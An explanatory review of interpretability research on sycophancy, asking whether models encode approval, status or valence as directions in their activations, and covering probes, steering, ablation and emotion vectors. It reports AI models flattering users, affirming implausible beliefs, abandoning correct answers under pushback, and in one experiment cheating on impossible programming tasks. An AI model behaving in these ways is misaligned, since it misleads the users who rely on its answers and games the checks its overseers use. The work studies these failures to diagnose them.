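# Searching model internals for representations of social approval and status

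## What researchers look for inside a model, and the methods they use

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text. After training it mostly on text from the internet, developers train it further to give answers that people rate highly. The resulting assistant often agrees with users, flatters them, or defers to those who claim to be experts, at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Researchers call this sycophancy.

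Most studies of sycophancy examine what models write, but some researchers examine the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes. They want to know whether anything in those numbers represents approval, rapport or social rank, and whether changing it changes how far the model goes along with people. This work requires access to a model's internals, so most of the experiments use open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The results may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

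### From human ratings to sycophancy

The suspicion that models represent approval comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known way to train on people's preferences. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to respond to questions. Next, they collect people's preferences between answers and use them to fit a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The scores only approximate what people want, so they can keep rising while the answers get worse. Lambert lists sycophancy among the common signs of this.

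Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when RLHF makes a model more sycophantic. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. For example, if a user states a false belief, the starting model might agree 20% of the time and correct the user 80% of the time. If agreeing earns one point more than correcting and β = 1, the weight on agreement grows from 0.2 to about 0.54 while the weight on correction stays at 0.8, so the trained model agrees about 40% of the time. If agreeing earned less than correcting, the same training would make the model agree less often.

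Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They added such a belief to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased agreement with the error on questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and reduced it on the rest. Human raters could lead reward models to favour agreement because they like supportive answers or because they share the user's misconception.

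In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT‑4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributed part of the fault to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In the company's assessment, the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The update had done well in automated tests, and trial users had liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but no pre-release test tracked sycophancy.

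Preference training does not fully explain sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 checkpoints (versions saved at successive stages of training) in five lineages of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" came before a multiple-choice question, every base model (a model fresh from the first phase of training) already shifted towards the named answer. A professor's claim caused a larger shift than the claim of a stranger who is usually wrong. Across ten comparisons of this kind on four datasets, the direction was the same in the base models and their released descendants in 196 of 200 cases. Much of the shift came from merely naming a letter, since "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement.

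In the other set-up, the user objected after the model had answered: "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their correct answers. Released models dropped more than half of the answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. Even in this set-up, preference training was not always the cause. In the Tülu‑3 lineage, the rate of dropped answers was highest after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and preference training then lowered it.

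A model may go along with a person for reasons that have little to do with being liked. It could defer to a professor, for example, because of a pattern in ordinary text, where professors tend to be right about their subject. It is therefore important for researchers to specify what kind of representation they mean.

### Three meanings of "social approval"

Researchers look for the approval a model expects or seeks, in the form of an internal estimate of how well a reader or rater will receive its answer. The preference-training account predicts something like this estimate, and it is the natural place to look for a cause of approval-seeking, meaning behaviour aimed at being liked or validated. Researchers also look for the approval a model expresses, such as praise or warmth in its text, and for the social standing it assigns to a speaker, meaning the person's rank in others' eyes based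 on authority, expertise, wealth or education.

A model can praise a user, defer to someone's status, or give in to an objection without doing the other two. An assistant can call a question brilliant and then correct its premise. It can also adopt a professor's wrong answer without praising the professor, or drop a right answer because an anonymous user objected. A model can also represent approval that has nothing to do with itself, as when it continues a novel and has to keep track of which characters admire each other. So finding a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes praise from neutral text is not enough to show that the model is trying to please anyone.

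All three are also easy to confuse with valence, which is how positive or negative a feeling or description is, because praise and many descriptions of successful people use positive words. Compliance here means going along with a person, whether by accepting a claim, dropping a correct answer or doing what is asked. Researchers need to distinguish between these behaviours because a change in one need not bring a change in the others.

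### Activations and directions

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokeniser that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. An activation is the list that the model computes for a token at a given layer. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) uses Gemma‑3‑4B‑it, a small open model with 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each activation. For a sentence of 20 tokens, this model computes 680 activations, one for each token at each layer.

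Each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the existing activation instead of replacing it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update, leaving out some rescaling, as

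x_next = x + attention(x) + feed-forward(x + attention(x)).

The residual stream is the running activation that each layer reads and adds to. Because it is a sum, a researcher can add another term to it, and the later layers will process that term with the rest.

An activation of 2,560 numbers is a point in a space of 2,560 dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space along which some property of the text or of the model's behaviour varies. Looking for an "approval direction" assumes that the model encodes approval roughly linearly, as a direction of this kind. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, find good support for the claim that models encode some properties linearly, but much weaker support for the claim that they encode all properties this way. They also describe superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents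 more properties than it has dimensions. If so, the directions must overlap, and shifting an activation along one can also change the properties represented by others.

### Methods for reading and changing activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits the idea to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio. Researchers have to choose which token's activation to read, or average over all the tokens, and the choice can change the result.

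Researchers can compute a difference-in-means vector without training by averaging a model's activations on examples with a property and subtracting the average on examples without it. The method works best when the difference between an example with the property and one without it points in a similar direction from pair to pair. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that differences pointing in conflicting directions cancel when averaged. A vector much shorter than the typical individual difference suggests that the pairs share no common direction.

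A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations alone, whereas the previous two methods start from a property that the researcher has chosen and labelled. The SAE is a separate network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Training rewards accuracy and penalises using many features at once. Zhang and colleagues give typical dictionary sizes of 16 to 128 times the length of the activation, which for Gemma‑3‑4B‑it would mean about 41,000 to 328,000 features. Researchers often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so a label such as "flattery" is an interpretation that needs testing. The approximation is also imperfect, some features never activate, and broad features can crowd out narrow ones.

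The logit lens translates an activation into words. A model's final step converts its last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. The Jacobian lens, a newer version, first estimates how a change at that layer usually affects the output. The two lenses give different directions for the same word. Zahedi and colleagues measured an average cosine between them of only 0.06 at layer 8 of Gemma‑3‑4B‑it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding the logit-lens direction at the last token made the model output the word, but to change the facts that the model reasoned from, they needed the Jacobian direction at an earlier token. Similarly, a "praise" vector might only make the words "great question" more likely.

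Activation steering means adding a multiple of a vector to a model's activations while it runs, to see how its behaviour changes. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the same place in the other, and see how the output changes. Zahedi and colleagues took a prompt asking for the capital of Russia and replaced the activation at "Russia" with the one from a matching prompt about Japan. The answer became Tokyo when they replaced the activation at layers up to 21, but stayed Moscow from layer 22 on, because the activations at later tokens already encoded the country. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that results depend on the prompts, how much of the model the researcher patches and the measure of success.

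### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose that activations have only three numbers, and that a researcher wants a direction for praise. Two texts with praise give the activations (5, 4, 2) and (7, 2, 0), whose average is (6, 3, 1). Two texts without praise give (1, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 2), whose average is (2, 0, 1). The difference-in-means vector is

w = (6, 3, 1) − (2, 0, 1) = (4, 3, 0).

The third number varies from text to text but has the same average in both groups, so it drops out.

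To score a new activation, the researcher projects it onto w by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in w and adding the results. (A strict projection would also divide by the length of w, here 5, but that changes every score by the same factor.) A new text with activation h = (4, 2, 5) scores 4×4 + 2×3 + 5×0 = 22. Texts with praise average 33 and texts without it average 8, so the new text falls just on the praise side of the halfway point, 20.5.

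AUROC summarises how well such scores rank a set of examples. It is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Here both texts with praise score higher than both texts without it, so the AUROC is 1.0, but four examples are very weak evidence.

Steering replaces h with h + αw, where α sets the strength. With α = −0.5, the activation becomes (2, 0.5, 5) and its score falls to 9.5, close to the scores of the texts without praise. The score falls by arithmetic alone, so researchers test the effect by letting the model continue from the altered activation and checking whether it writes less praise.

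Now suppose that the researcher also has a valence vector, v = (1, 0, 1), and worries that w picks up cheerfulness as well as praise. Orthogonal projection removes from w whatever lies along v:

w′ = w − (w·v / v·v) v = (4, 3, 0) − (4/2)(1, 0, 1) = (2, 3, −2).

The dot stands for the same multiply-and-add operation as before. The result is at right angles to v, since 2×1 + 3×0 − 2×1 = 0.

| Text | Activation | Score on w | Score on w′, valence removed |
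|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | (5, 4, 2) | 32 | 18 |
| Praise | (7, 2, 0) | 34 | 20 |
| No praise | (1, 1, 0) | 7 | 5 |
| No praise | (3, −1, 2) | 9 | −1 |
| New text | (4, 2, 5) | 22 | 4 |

The original four texts still separate cleanly. The halfway point is now 10.5, so the new text, which scores 4 and had looked like praise only because it was cheerful, falls on the side without praise.

A researcher can apply the same formula to an activation. Removing the part of h along w leaves (0.48, −0.64, 5), which scores zero on w. This is a form of ablation, and it removes only as much of w as each activation contains, whereas steering adds the same amount to every activation.

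### Five tests for a proposed direction

The decoding test asks whether a probe or vector can pick out the property in examples that weren't used to build it. A good score shows that the activations carry some linearly readable trace of the property. Fresh examples matter because a probe with 2,560 weights can separate a few hundred training examples by chance. As a further check, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compare their vectors' AUROC with a baseline that uses random labels.

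Decoding alone is weak evidence that a model represents a property, because the words of a text may reveal it. The wording test compares the probe with a classifier that doesn't use the model's activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a typical baseline, which counts the words in each prompt, gives more weight to rare words, and fits the same kind of classifier as the probe to the weighted counts. Such baselines can be strong. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), word counts alone identified the type of thinking a question called for with 73% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

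A harder version of the test uses texts with misleading wording. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the capabilities a request needed with 94% accuracy, compared with 86% for the best text-only classifier. On requests with misleading wording, the figures fell to 60% and 39%, so the probes' lead grew from 8 to 21 percentage points. Such a lead shows that the probes aren't relying only on wording patterns the baseline can detect, though they may still be using subtler ones. A test on social standing needs its own baseline, because job titles and styles of speech reveal so much about it.

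Neither result shows that a direction affects behaviour, so researchers test this by steering. A large push to an activation in almost any direction can change what a model writes, so the random-vector test compares the chosen vector with random vectors of the same length. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports such a comparison on 2,400 outputs from an OLMo model. A random direction lowered the rate under study by 6.6 percentage points at one steering strength and 7.8 at another. Relative to the random direction, the chosen one moved the rate up by 24 points or down by 18 at the first strength, and up by 34 or down by 25 at the second. Passing this test rules out the explanation that any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. However, a single random vector is a weak control, since another might have had a different effect.

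A vector can have a larger effect than random vectors and still change too many behaviours. If a supposed approval vector makes a model agree with false claims, agree with true claims and write more exclamation marks, "approval" is a poor name for it. The specificity test therefore measures behaviours that should not change. Vennemeyer and colleagues divide the change in the target behaviour by the largest change in any other behaviour they track. For example, a 40-point rise in praise with a 4-point shift in agreement gives a ratio of 10. Researchers can also remove a rival direction from the vector, such as valence in the worked example, and steer with the remainder. A specific effect rules out general damage to the model and a broad push towards agreement, but only to the extent that the other tracked behaviours would reveal them.

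The use test, the most demanding, is whether the model relies on the direction when nobody is steering it. Activations can contain information that doesn't affect the output, and steering can push them to values they never reach in normal operation. Zahedi and colleagues found a clear case of unused information with questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The intermediate answer, Texas, was readable both at "Dallas" and at the position where the model gives its answer. Swapping it for another state or country at the city's name could redirect the answer in 92–98% of cases, but the model did not use it at the answer position. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports near-perfect internal representations that researchers could not use to correct a model's errors.

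The use test checks whether a behaviour weakens when researchers remove the direction from an unsteered model's activations, or patch in activations from a matching prompt that lacks the property. If sycophancy falls while the model's other abilities hold up, the model was using the direction, and it wasn't merely readable from the activations. A null result is harder to interpret, because the model may also carry the same information elsewhere. A direction that passes the steering tests but fails this one may still be a practical way to change a model, but it doesn't explain why the unsteered model flatters people.

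## Sentiment and valence directions

Approval is easy to confuse with valence, so it helps to know how models represent positivity in general. Researchers have studied positivity both as valence and as sentiment, the attitude a text expresses.

### A sentiment direction in small models

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) is the usual starting point. They studied GPT‑2 and Pythia, two early families of open models, in versions with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They filled in a short film review template with positive or negative words, as in "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it". They then computed a sentiment direction from the activations at the adjectives in five ways, including a difference-in-means vector and a linear probe. In the first layer of GPT‑2 small, the five directions had cosines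 of 0.73 to 0.99 with each other, compared with at most about 0.02 for a random direction.

The direction responded to more than individual words. In "You never fail", the score at "fail" was negative in the first layers and became positive in later layers, once the model had processed the negation. The score flipped in 78–100% of 27 negated examples, depending on how the researchers computed the direction.

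To test whether the direction affected the output, Tigges and colleagues patched only the part of an activation that lay along it. If u is the direction scaled to length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h + (h_other·u − h·u) u,

where h_other comes from a text with the opposite sentiment. They tried this in Pythia‑1.4B on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews with human labels. At the best layer, the swap reversed the model's verdict in 17% of cases with the difference-in-means vector, and in 53.5% with a direction that they had trained to make such swaps effective. A random direction managed 0.6%.

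They then took reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia‑2.8B already classified correctly, and removed the trained direction from every token at every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Chance is 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one point. The sentiment direction therefore passes the use test, at least for this task in this small model.

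Nearly half of the loss in accuracy came from punctuation. When the researchers removed the direction only at commas, accuracy fell by 18 points, or 36% of its margin above chance. A comma has no sentiment of its own, but the model had gathered the sentiment of the preceding words at the commas.

Names can hold such summaries too. In another task, Pythia‑2.8B was given a prompt in which John hates parties and Mary loves them, and had to complete "John feels very" with a word such as "excited" or "nervous". Attention at the second "John" went mainly to the comma after the phrase about John's tastes, and later layers read the result from the repeated name. Patching the commas alone weakened the model's preference for the right word by 37%, about as much as patching the words before them (38%). With 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each person's sentence, patching the full stops had slightly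 more effect than patching the sentences they ended. A probe that reads only the emotional words could therefore miss the information that the model uses later.

### How much one direction covers

Tigges and colleagues suspected that their direction might combine several narrower ones. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined this in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers started from 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. GPT‑4o described each event with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers). This gave 3,536 texts, which let the researchers compare good and bad outcomes while keeping the event, tone and audience the same.

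Subtracting the activation for the bad outcome from the activation for the good one in each pair, then averaging over 155 events, gave a shared sentiment direction. On held-out events, the average difference for each tone or audience pointed almost the same way, with a median cosine of 0.953 to 0.975.

For individual pairs, however, the shared direction accounted for only 17–30% of the squared length of a typical difference. Removing it left 83–91% of the length, since √(1 − 0.17) is about 0.91. The two results are compatible because averaging over many events cancels what is peculiar to each event.

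Some of the remainder varied systematically with tone and audience. Erasing three dimensions associated with tone or audience cut the researchers' measures of that property to 46–64% of their original level, while erasing three random dimensions had almost no effect. In Llama, they also steered with tone vectors after removing the shared sentiment direction from them. In blind comparisons with controls, GPT‑4o chose the steered output as the better match for the target tone 92.8% of the time. The outcome stayed good or bad as requested in 150 of 152 outputs. The steering result comes from one model and relies on GPT‑4o's judgement, though a second model judge gave a similar figure.

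A vector built from warm and plain replies could therefore contain an enthusiastic tone as well as positive sentiment. Subtracting a single valence vector, as in the three-dimensional example earlier, may also leave much of the positivity in place. For example, in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026), a probe on Qwen3‑4B separated positive from negative film reviews with an AUROC of 0.909. After the researchers removed a valence direction and retrained the probe, it still scored 0.907.

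This is consistent with the 76% loss in Pythia. A retrained probe can use any trace of sentiment left in the activations, whereas the Pythia experiment tested the model's own answers without retraining it. Because such traces can remain, projecting out one valence direction doesn't guarantee that a proposed approval vector is free of valence.

### Choices that follow hidden valence

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether a valence direction affects a model's choices and not only its wording, using seven open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They built a difference-in-means vector from first-person passages about pleasant states, such as relief and contentment, and unpleasant ones, such as dread and frustration.

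Each model visited two meaningless zones with names like "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". It wrote a few sentences about each zone six times, then chose where to continue. Steering towards positive valence during visits to one zone made the model describe that zone more cheerfully and choose it more often. The model may have chosen it only because it had read its own cheerful descriptions, so the researchers also ran a version in which the text could not reveal which zone had been steered.

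In that version, the model wrote every passage without steering. Berg and Kaiser then ran the finished transcript through the model again and added the valence vector only at the tokens for one zone. The words were identical in every condition. The difference lay in the key-value cache, the stored results of processing earlier tokens, which attention reads when the model produces the next one. Steering was off when the model chose. The researchers measured

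m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

and subtracted the value of m for the same transcript without any steering. A difference of 0.69 would mean that steering had doubled the odds of choosing that zone.

In OLMo‑2‑32B, the difference rose steadily with the strength and sign of the steering, while random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects. The effect was robust in five of the seven models, all but Qwen3‑32B and Gemma‑3‑27B. In every model that showed the effect, it reversed when the question was which zone the model would rather avoid. In the five models, vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow also had smaller effects than valence, so a general reaction to steering is unlikely to explain the results.

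The researchers then gave the same transcripts to versions of OLMo‑2‑32B from successive stages of training. The hidden effect was nearly absent in the base model and small after supervised fine-tuning. It emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Valence vectors from the different stages had cosine similarities close to 1, so preference training seems to have connected an existing representation to choice. This result comes from only one model lineage and may not apply to sycophancy, since Yao and colleagues found base models that already shifted towards an answer the user had named.

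The experiment also doesn't measure compliance, since no user wants the model to pick a particular zone. It provides little evidence that models pursue positive states, either. When Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo‑2‑32B tools for changing its own steering, the model removed strong negative steering on about 35% of turns, compared with about 7% for random vectors. It switched on positive steering in 13.5% of conversations, not reliably more than the 10% among models that had experienced no steering.

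### Why positivity is not approval

A representation of approval needs a holder (who approves), a target (who or what they approve of) and a sign (positive or negative), whereas a representation of positivity needs only a sign. For example, "The critic loved it, but I did not" expresses two attitudes to the same film. Swapping "the critic" and "I" reverses both attitudes but leaves the overall balance of positive and negative unchanged.

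Research on sentiment analysis distinguished the holder of a sentiment from its target before the work on model internals. *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (2020) compares a reviewer who calls a film slow and boring with one who reports that Stella found it so, which changes the holder but not the sentiment towards the film. *Who Blames or Endorses Whom?* (2021) adds the target, with 16,228 labelled sentences about pairs of entities in the news. Language models have confused holder and target. In an example from *Large Language Models in Targeted Sentiment Analysis* (2024), Yulia has a low opinion of her husband, but the models reported a negative attitude towards Yulia.

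In the hidden-valence experiments, steering mostly affected whether the model treated a zone as good or bad for anyone, rather than how it represented one person's view of the zone. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the transcripts so that a person called Maya visited the zones, then steered the passages about her visits. This changed the model's own choice about as much as steering the passages about its own visits did, with ratios of 0.99 to 1.08 in three models. When the model and Maya both visited, steering also changed the model's prediction for Sam, who had never been to either zone.

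Williams (2026) points out in *Do bots feel bad?* that thinking a friend is upset is different from being upset, and that researchers found emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that recur regardless of which speaker has the emotion.

The party task in Pythia shows that even a small model can track two people's attitudes separately. The model did this partly by storing the attitudes at different commas and names, so the location of a sentiment helped identify who held it. But both attitudes were about parties, and neither person had an opinion of the other.

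### Testing for a directed attitude

The closest thing to a test of direction concerns pain. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) computed a vector for pain in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and applied it to short conversations. On a standardised scale, conversations in which the user mistreated the model averaged +0.43, those in which the user was suffering averaged −0.60, and neutral ones averaged −0.35. On vectors for fear and negative emotion, conversations in which the user was suffering scored higher than those in which the user mistreated the model.

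The researchers then redirected the insults from the model to the user, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". The pain score fell in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the type of insult. The wording had barely changed, so the target mattered. However, the user was the speaker in both versions, so the test didn't vary who held the attitude. The researchers also read the activations just before the model replied, which leaves open whether the vector tracks the model's own pain or that of whoever speaks next. Praise for the model scored −0.10, above neutral conversation. On a scale from approval to disapproval, praise should have scored furthest from insults, so the vector isn't an approval vector in reverse.

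A test for directed approval would have to vary both who approves and who is approved of. The design proposed below, which none of these researchers ran, uses two people and gives each attitude a value of +1 or −1.

| Text | Anna towards Ben | Ben towards Anna | Total positivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna admires Ben, and Ben admires Anna | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Anna admires Ben, but Ben despises Anna | +1 | −1 | 0 |
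| Ben admires Anna, but Anna despises Ben | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Anna despises Ben, and Ben despises Anna | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Suppose a researcher wants to detect whether Anna approves of Ben, but has a vector that measures only total positivity. Comparing each text where she approves with each where she doesn't gives four pairs. The vector ranks three correctly and ties on the fourth. Counting a tie as half, its AUROC is 3.5/4 = 0.875, which looks like good evidence that the vector measures approval. On the tied pair alone, its AUROC is 0.5. The two texts in that pair contain the same words, so a word-count baseline also scores 0.5 on them. The test should give this pair most of the weight.

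A probe could also learn word order, because in all four texts the person who holds an attitude comes before its target. The test should therefore include sentences that put the target first, such as "Ben is the person Anna admires", and use names and verbs that were not in the probe's training data.

If a researcher alters the model's representation of Anna's view of Ben, the model should answer differently when asked whether Anna admires Ben, but not when asked whether Ben admires Anna. Steering with a plain positivity vector would tend to make both attitudes more positive.

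Such a test might fail to find a single approval direction even in a model that keeps track of who approves of whom. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that Pythia and LLaMA models link a shape to its colour by adding matching tag-like vectors to both. If models represent attitudes similarly, approval would be sentiment combined with tags for its holder and target. Researchers could then train a separate probe for each party's attitude, as *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) did for the beliefs of different characters.

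A test relevant to sycophancy would have to involve the user and the assistant. A researcher could compare activations when a user praises the assistant's answer with activations when the user praises a colleague's answer in the same words. To measure the approval a model expects, the researcher would have to use activations from before the user reacts, because afterwards the praise is already in the model's input.

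## Emotion vectors and agreement with the user

The valence experiments above measured what a model prefers, but not whether positive emotion makes it agree with a user. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They work at Anthropic, which develops Claude, so they could read and change the model's activations. They computed vectors for 171 emotions and measured how steering with some of them changed the model's replies to users with implausible beliefs.

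### How the researchers built the vectors

Claude wrote the source texts. For each emotion, it produced 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. The main character had to feel the emotion, but the story could not name it or use a direct synonym. This gave 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all.

The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations within each one, starting from the 50th token because the opening words may not yet reveal the emotion. For each emotion, they then averaged the results across its stories and subtracted the average over all 171 emotions. This removes what the stories have in common, such as being short fiction about people.

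Some of what remained had nothing to do with emotion. To remove it, they ran neutral dialogues through the model and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They kept enough of these directions to account for half of the variance in the neutral activations. If m_e is the average activation for emotion e, m is the average over all emotions, and p_1 to p_K are the neutral directions scaled to length 1, the emotion vector is

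v_e = (m_e − m) − Σ_k [(m_e − m)·p_k] p_k.

This is the orthogonal projection from the worked example, applied to several directions at once.

Each vector represents an emotion relative to the average emotion, which isn't neutral. In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) classed 103 of the 171 emotions as negative and 68 as positive. For this reason alone, the vectors for "loving", "happy" and "calm" probably all contain some general positivity.

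The direction along which the 171 emotion vectors varied most correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is), and the second correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal (how calm or intense it is). The vectors responded to meaning as well as wording. When a user reported taking a painkiller, changing only the dose from safe to life-threatening made the "terrified" vector more active.

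### Steering between flattery and harshness

The sycophancy test used hand-written prompts in which users made claims that were very unlikely to be true. Compliance here means accepting such a claim or failing to challenge it. One user believed their late grandfather was communicating by flickering the lights. The "loving" vector was strongly active while the model affirmed the user's experience, and less active when the model gently mentioned the brain's tendency to find patterns.

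That activity is weak evidence of a link to sycophancy, because the vector is active before many kinds of reply. On all eight prompts in a separate set, it rose between the end of the user's message and the start of the model's answer. It rose even when the user had put their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency and the model went on to object.

Steering provides better evidence. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector raised sycophancy scores. Subtracting any of them lowered sycophancy but made the replies harsher. Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made the replies harsher but had mixed effects on sycophancy. A general reaction to being steered can't explain these results, because the effects differed between emotions.

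In one example, a user claimed to have painted a flood six months before it happened and was scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely put this down to coincidence, asked how many paintings had not come true, and suggested a dated, witnessed test. With the "loving" vector added at a strength of +0.1 (a tenth of the typical length of an activation), the model dropped those objections, suggested that the user might be "painting with extraordinary intuition", and recommended painting hope and healing.

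With "loving" subtracted at −0.1, the model raised much the same objections as it had without steering, but more bluntly and without acknowledging the user's fear. The content changed little because the unsteered reply had already rejected the claim. Subtracting "calm" at the same strength had a more drastic effect. The model swore, declared that the user was having a breakdown and demanded in capital letters that they see a psychiatrist.

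The vectors fail the specificity test for an approval direction. Boosting "calm" made the model more sycophantic, but steering with it also changed the model's harshness and how often it cheated, which has little to do with pleasing anyone. On programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, the model cheated about 65% of the time with "calm" strongly suppressed and about 10% of the time with it strongly boosted.

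The experiment also does not include the use test, because the researchers steered with the vectors instead of ablating them. The results show that emotion vectors can change sycophancy in Claude, but not how much of Claude's ordinary sycophancy depends on them.

### Whose emotions the vectors represent

If the "loving" vector represented the assistant's feelings towards the user, it would be a natural candidate for a representation of approval. Sofroniew and colleagues checked this using dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant had randomly chosen emotions. For each emotion, they computed separate vectors for the speaker and the other party.

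The vector for the speaker's emotion was nearly the same whether the human or the assistant was speaking. The vector for the other party's emotion was also similar in both cases, but nearly at right angles to the speaker's. Replacing the two roles with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave the same pattern. The model therefore distinguishes the speaker from the other party and uses the same vectors for any character in either position.

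In the terms of the previous section, these vectors carry a sign and some information about the holder, but the experiment does not show that they carry a target. An active "loving" vector in the grandfather conversation could reflect warmth towards the user, tenderness towards the grandfather, or an upcoming affectionate phrase. The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words. The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state that belonged to one character, and found no convincing evidence of one. Their experiments do not separate approval-seeking from positive emotion, an issue that follow-up work such as *The Geometry of Yes* addresses.

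A test closer to approval compared how the base model and the finished model react to praise. It used the same emotion vectors in both models and read the activations just before the reply. When a user called the model the wisest AI they had met and "basically perfect", the finished model had lower activity than the base model for "happy", "excited" and "jubilant", and higher activity for "vulnerable", "uneasy" and "troubled". The base model wrote that it was flattered but not perfect, while the finished model disagreed with the praise and added that it was a bit uncomfortable.

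This change wasn't specific to praise, though it looks like a learned resistance to flattery. Training shifted the emotion vectors in much the same way on neutral questions as on emotionally difficult ones, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two sets of changes. It generally shifted them towards subdued emotions and away from exuberant or spiteful ones.

Another prompt came from a user who had stopped talking to most people because only the model seemed to listen. The "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active in both versions of the model, but the finished version told the user directly that it was concerned. These vectors can therefore be strongly active even when the model disagrees with the user.

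### Arousal and valence in Llama

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) separated valence from arousal and disagreed that valence explains the effect of the "happy", "loving" and "calm" vectors, even though all three emotions are positive. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a dataset of 211,225 texts labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. For each emotion, they computed a difference-in-means vector against the neutral texts, using the activations at the last token.

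They then asked the model to rate the valence and arousal of each emotion word, and used regression to find the two directions among the emotion vectors that best matched the ratings. The correlations were 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. The researchers made the two directions perpendicular so that they could steer with one at a time.

The sycophancy test used multiple-choice questions about politics, philosophy and language research. Each user stated an opinion first, and compliance was the share of answers that matched it. On the political questions, the unsteered model matched the user 78% of the time. Reducing arousal at a strength of 0.30 lowered this to 61%, and increasing arousal raised it to 84%. On the philosophy questions, the baseline was 69%, and the same kind of steering kept the rate between 65% and 71%. Steering along nine random directions had almost no effect.

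Changing valence had less predictable effects than changing arousal, which shifted agreement in the same direction across the three sets of questions. Lowering valence reduced agreement on the political questions to 47%, a much larger change than arousal produced. On the language-research questions, both lowering and raising valence reduced agreement, from 97% to 91% and 85% respectively. But a baseline of 97% leaves almost no room for an increase, so these questions are a poor test of whether anything raises sycophancy.

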